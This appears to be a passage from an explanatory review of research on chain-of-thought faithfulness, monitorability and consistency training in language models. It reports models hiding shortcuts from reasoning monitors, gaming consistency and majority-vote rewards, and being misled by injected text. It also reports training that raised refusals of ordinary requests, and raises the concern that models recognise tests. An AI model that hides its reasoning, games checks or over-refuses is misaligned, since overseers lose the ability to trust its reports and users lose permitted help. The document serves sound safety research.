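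Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer may still be faithful, just as a person who decides quickly may still explain the decision accurately. To test whether a model had already settled on its answer, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts the written reasoning short and asks for the answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the model had probably settled on it already. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models' answers were most often the same with and without written reasoning when the models had strong beliefs about a question, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. Testing whether a model settled on its answer early is therefore a poor way to test whether its reasoning is faithful.

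### Reporting a solver's verdict

When a solver decides a question, researchers know where the answer came from and can compare it directly with the model's account. Huang and Deng (2026) made this comparison with five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. A solver decided whether a set of formulas could all be true at once, a separate check confirmed the verdict, and a model reported the result to the user. The "narration gap" is the step between the verified verdict and what the user reads, where errors can enter.

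With neutral instructions, four of the five models reported all of the solver's verdicts correctly, and the fifth reversed 4 out of 240. When the input also contained text designed to mislead, the models gave the user the opposite conclusion 61 per cent of the time. In more than half of these cases, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then contradicted it, so a program that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed the error. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced the rate of opposite conclusions to 14 per cent.

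In ordinary use, the narration gap appears to be small, though Huang and Deng did not test the strongest models. It matters most when a system reads documents from unvetted sources. Huang and Deng recommend having a program state the conclusion directly from the verdict, so the model cannot reverse it. This works for a yes-or-no result, but a model would still have to write any explanation of why the formulas conflict.

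### Reasoning that models do not write down

A checker can't examine steps that a model never writes, and models now need to write fewer of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

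One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when instructed to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

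Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when initial training makes a model better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design also improve it.

If a model does the hard part of a problem without writing it down, the written steps may be true and consistent but leave a large gap. A strict checker will report the gap. VeriCoT may instead fill it, in which case a pass depends partly on reasoning that the checker's own model added.

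Defenders of step checking can reply that a written argument, like a mathematical proof, can be judged without knowing how it was produced. If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true. Lean could check OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on this basis. Judging the text can also expose bad reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models solving hard mathematics problems sometimes reached a right answer through a step that didn't follow, and then called the same step illogical when asked about it separately.

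The reply is convincing for deductive arguments, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. It is weaker when a model weighs evidence. Suppose a model reads a file and concludes that Dana probably lost the pharmacy key, citing three true facts that point to her. If it leaves out that Eli signed for the key that morning, the conclusion may be unreasonable given everything in the file, even if every written step is reasonable given the facts listed. A checker that reads only the steps will approve the argument. Asking the model separately whether Eli lost the key might bring out the missing fact.

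## Whether consistency remains informative once it is optimised

Most of the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from models that were not trained to pass consistency checks. A model rewarded for passing them can learn to do so without becoming more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Paleka and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect their own forecasting checks.

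### The case for training on consistency

Developers usually train a model on one output at a time. In *Position*, Pres and colleagues argue that this misses failures that appear only when several outputs are compared. In their example, one user suggests that the food additive MSG is safe, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Another suggests that it is harmful, and the model agrees that people should not eat too much of it. Each reply looks acceptable alone, but together they show the model telling users what they already believe.

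Pres and colleagues propose scoring related outputs together. A function φ returns 0 if the outputs y₁ to yₙ stand in the right relation, given the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and −1 if they don't. Training then tries to maximise

L + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where L is an ordinary training objective, E is the average over outputs sampled from the model, and λ sets the importance of consistency. If 10 per cent of the groups contain a violation, the penalty is 0.1λ. This turns the kind of rule that Fluri and colleagues test into a reward.

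In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues mathematically that more data won't remove some of these failures. Suppose 80 per cent of formal texts assert a claim and 80 per cent of informal texts deny it. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell it at 0.8, and make 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. The model already does what its training rewards, so fixing the problem requires training that compares the two contexts.

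Critics might object that defining consistency is as hard as fixing the failures directly. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether answers conflict is easier than writing consistent ones. That is plausible for the two replies about MSG, but less so for fifty interacting claims. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training may harm tasks that need flexibility, but argue that a more predictable model could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work.

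They also consider the safety objection that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They reply that a model that describes itself reliably should be easier to oversee, but they still want separate tests for deception.

### Easy ways to pass

A forecaster can pass several of the ten checks by always answering 50 per cent, and a model that makes only vague claims will rarely contradict itself. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding helpful, specific answers as well as consistency, or limiting how far training moves a model from its original behaviour.

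Pres and colleagues encountered this problem in *Self-CTRL*, which trains a model's descriptions of its behaviour and the behaviour itself to match. Without safeguards, the trained models often reported that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. A model could also have achieved a perfect match by saying it would refuse every request and then refusing them all. The researchers therefore asked models for specific rules and penalised refusals that a model's stated rule did not require.

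The results depended on whether the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions or its behaviour. To test the descriptions, they had a second model use them to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 per cent of these requests before the researchers trained its descriptions and 92 per cent afterwards. Training its behaviour instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1 to 10 per cent.

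Training the behaviour also raised the consistency score, which Llama itself assigned as judge, but it did not make the descriptions more useful to another model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used them to predict Llama's refusals, its predictions were worse than without them, and the gap was larger than before training.

Consistency training can bring a model closer to the truth if one side of the comparison is already reliable. In another *Self-CTRL* experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins but could not state the biases of many of them. The researchers rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own simulated flips. On ten coins left out of this step, its stated biases matched the true ones with an R² of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.69. The method worked because the model had learned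 to simulate the flips from accurate data.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts consistent also makes them more accurate. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, adjusts a model's forecasts without retraining the model:

1. It writes a question related to the original question P, such as "not P".
2. It asks the model, GPT-4o-mini, for a separate forecast on each question.
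3. It finds the consistent probabilities to which a trader would move these forecasts to guarantee the largest profit.
4. It returns the new probability for P.

If the model gives 0.9 to P and 0.3 to "not P", the trader moves them to about 0.82 and 0.18, so the system returns 0.82.

The adjusted forecasts can still conflict. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system combines the first two forecasts to answer the original question, giving 0.55, and the last two to answer the first paraphrase, giving 0.65. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on its own output up to four times. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few checks.

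The table gives the results after four rounds on questions from news articles. The middle columns show the average violation on the arbitrage measure, and lower numbers are better throughout.

| Checks used for the adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
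| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each version improved on the checks used to adjust it. But adjusting for Negation more than doubled the violations of Cond and made the forecasts less accurate. The ExpEvidence version had smaller average violations on all ten checks and a slightly better Brier score. Overall, Paleka and colleagues found that the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the checks not used for adjustment.

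Correcting two forecasts that should add up to 1 can improve their average score whatever happens. But the table scores only the original questions, and accuracy on those can still fall. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to P and 0.5 to "not P", and P happens. Lowering each forecast by 0.2 improves the average score from 0.13 to 0.09, but worsens the score for P alone from 0.01 to 0.09. If a model forecasts negated questions less well, the adjustment will tend to worsen its forecasts on the original questions. GPT-5.1 did forecast negated questions less well in tests by Yuan and colleagues, with a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations.

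### Using the evidence behind each forecast

The reasons given for two conflicting forecasts might show which one to change, which the forecasts alone do not. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read the reasons as well as the numbers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the news, forecast each question separately and gave its reasons. The trained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is smaller, then read all the related questions with their forecasts and reasons, and produced new forecasts.

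The researchers trained the smaller model with three penalties of almost equal weight: one for inaccurate forecasts, one for inconsistent forecasts, and one for moving far from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. Training used questions that resolved before March 2026, and the final test used 1,587 questions released between May and July.

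The new forecasts had a 9.3 per cent better Brier score than GPT-5.1's, and violations fell by 82 to 90 per cent. The researchers also removed parts of the method and tried simpler alternatives. In this table, a negative number is an improvement on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among forecasts that should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
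| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The penalty for inconsistency made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasons. When GPT-5.1 was given the same groups of questions and told to make the forecasts consistent, it removed every violation but became less accurate.

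Yuan and colleagues measured consistency only on the three kinds of relation they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the method would improve other checks, such as Cond.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy changes the model itself by training it against a trader. The model gives probabilities to claims such as "this river is longer than that one", to their negations, and to the same claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The trader looks for bets that guarantee a profit, and training penalises the model in proportion to that profit. If the model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the trader's profit per unit staked is

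|p + q − 1| / 2

When the same claim appears in two formats, the profit is half the difference between the two probabilities. The model also trains on factual questions with known answers, and a control model trains only on those questions.

In the first experiment, which used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the trader's median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But in two of the four training runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required it to combine two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, in which the model gave either a probability of 50 per cent to every claim or extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but bore little relation to the truth. The trader cannot profit from a model that gives 99 per cent to a false claim and 1 per cent to its negation, because the two probabilities are consistent.

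A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known, and gave less weight to the trader's profit. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard set in advance. The median profit on negations was 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the control. Violations of transitivity, which the trader had never bet on, fell below the original model's level.

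Dragonevskiy then removed the trader and kept the accuracy penalty. Profit from asking the same question in two formats rose from 0.041 to 0.137, so the trader had caused the earlier improvement there. On negations, the accuracy penalty alone produced part of the improvement.

The settings did not carry over directly to a larger model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs collapsed, though four later runs with adjusted settings were all stable. Before this training, the larger model was already almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but it was also close to certain about most claims. A model can get a high coherence score this way without knowing whether the claims are true.

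### Training on a model's own majority answers

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself, without supplying the right answers. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method, test-time reinforcement learning, that has a model answer a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The trained model could become more accurate than the majority votes it had learned from, and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true answers.

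In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued this kind of training for longer. They used the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled 32 responses to each problem. At its peak, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled. On two of three training sets, the method did about as well as training on the correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy earns the maximum reward under the training rule, because identical answers always match the majority.

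When trained on only 30 problems, however, the model settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that its answers reached full agreement before it had any reason to find a single answer it could give to every problem.

They also found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers.
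- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so that the changing model could not influence its own targets.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This worked even when they chose those problems by how often the model's answers agreed, which requires no known answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise separates the reward from the current model, and adds a second view of the data as a further check.

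None of these methods guarantees that the majority is right. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right one 35 per cent of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer will almost always win the vote, and each round of training will make it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

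*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes majorities that depend on which samples happened to come up from those that stay wrong however many samples the model gives. It proposes a remedy for only the first kind, because the second generally can't be identified without outside information. The method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

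### When training changes the text

A model can also improve its score by changing what it writes without changing how it behaves. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

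This experiment did not test consistency training, because the penalty concerned shortcuts rather than contradictions and the model was not rewarded for a consistency score. It is still relevant because step checkers such as VeriCoT and LogicTrack read the same kind of text. If developers rewarded a model for passing such a checker, its score could rise because it had learned to reason better or because it had learned to leave out the steps most likely to fail.

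### Comparing the safeguards

The failures above call for different safeguards. This table compares four of them on three simple ways of gaming a consistency score.

| Safeguard | 50% for every forecast | Confident falsehoods that fit together | The same answer to every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks left out of training | Caught if they include Cond | Missed | Caught if some answers must differ |
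| Questions chosen by an adversary | Caught if it can use Cond | Missed | Caught if it can ask for answers that must differ |
| Outside evidence | Caught where the evidence is strong | Caught where the evidence is relevant | Caught where the evidence is relevant |
| Separate accuracy tests | Caught | Caught on questions with known answers | Caught |

Checks left out of training are most useful when they test a different rule. ArbitrageForecaster improved on the Negation check with every round while getting worse on the Cond check, which someone tracking only Negation would have missed. New questions that test the same rule are a weaker safeguard. A check also loses some of its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, because they are then optimising for it too.

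An adversary can find conflicts that a fixed list would miss. Paleka and colleagues suggest training one to choose questions that the model is likely to answer inconsistently. Dragonevskiy similarly trained a small trader network to choose between genuine bets and decoys, which were not labelled. It learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine bets, up from about half. But a better adversary doesn't make a model more truthful. The trader in Dragonevskiy's first experiment already made the best possible bets of the kinds allowed, and half of those runs still collapsed.

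Outside evidence can help decide which of two conflicting answers to change. Yuan and colleagues used the reasons behind GPT-5.1's forecasts in this way, and external tools can help in mathematics. The evidence can still mislead if it is wrong or if the model selects only what supports its answer.

Accuracy tests are the most direct safeguard, but they require known answers, which consistency checks are meant to avoid, though perhaps not many. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 problems, 1 per cent of their hardest set, to find a good point to stop training. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same point, so a small set could be enough to detect a collapse that affected all of them. It would be less useful if a model stayed accurate on questions people can check but became consistently wrong on those they can't.
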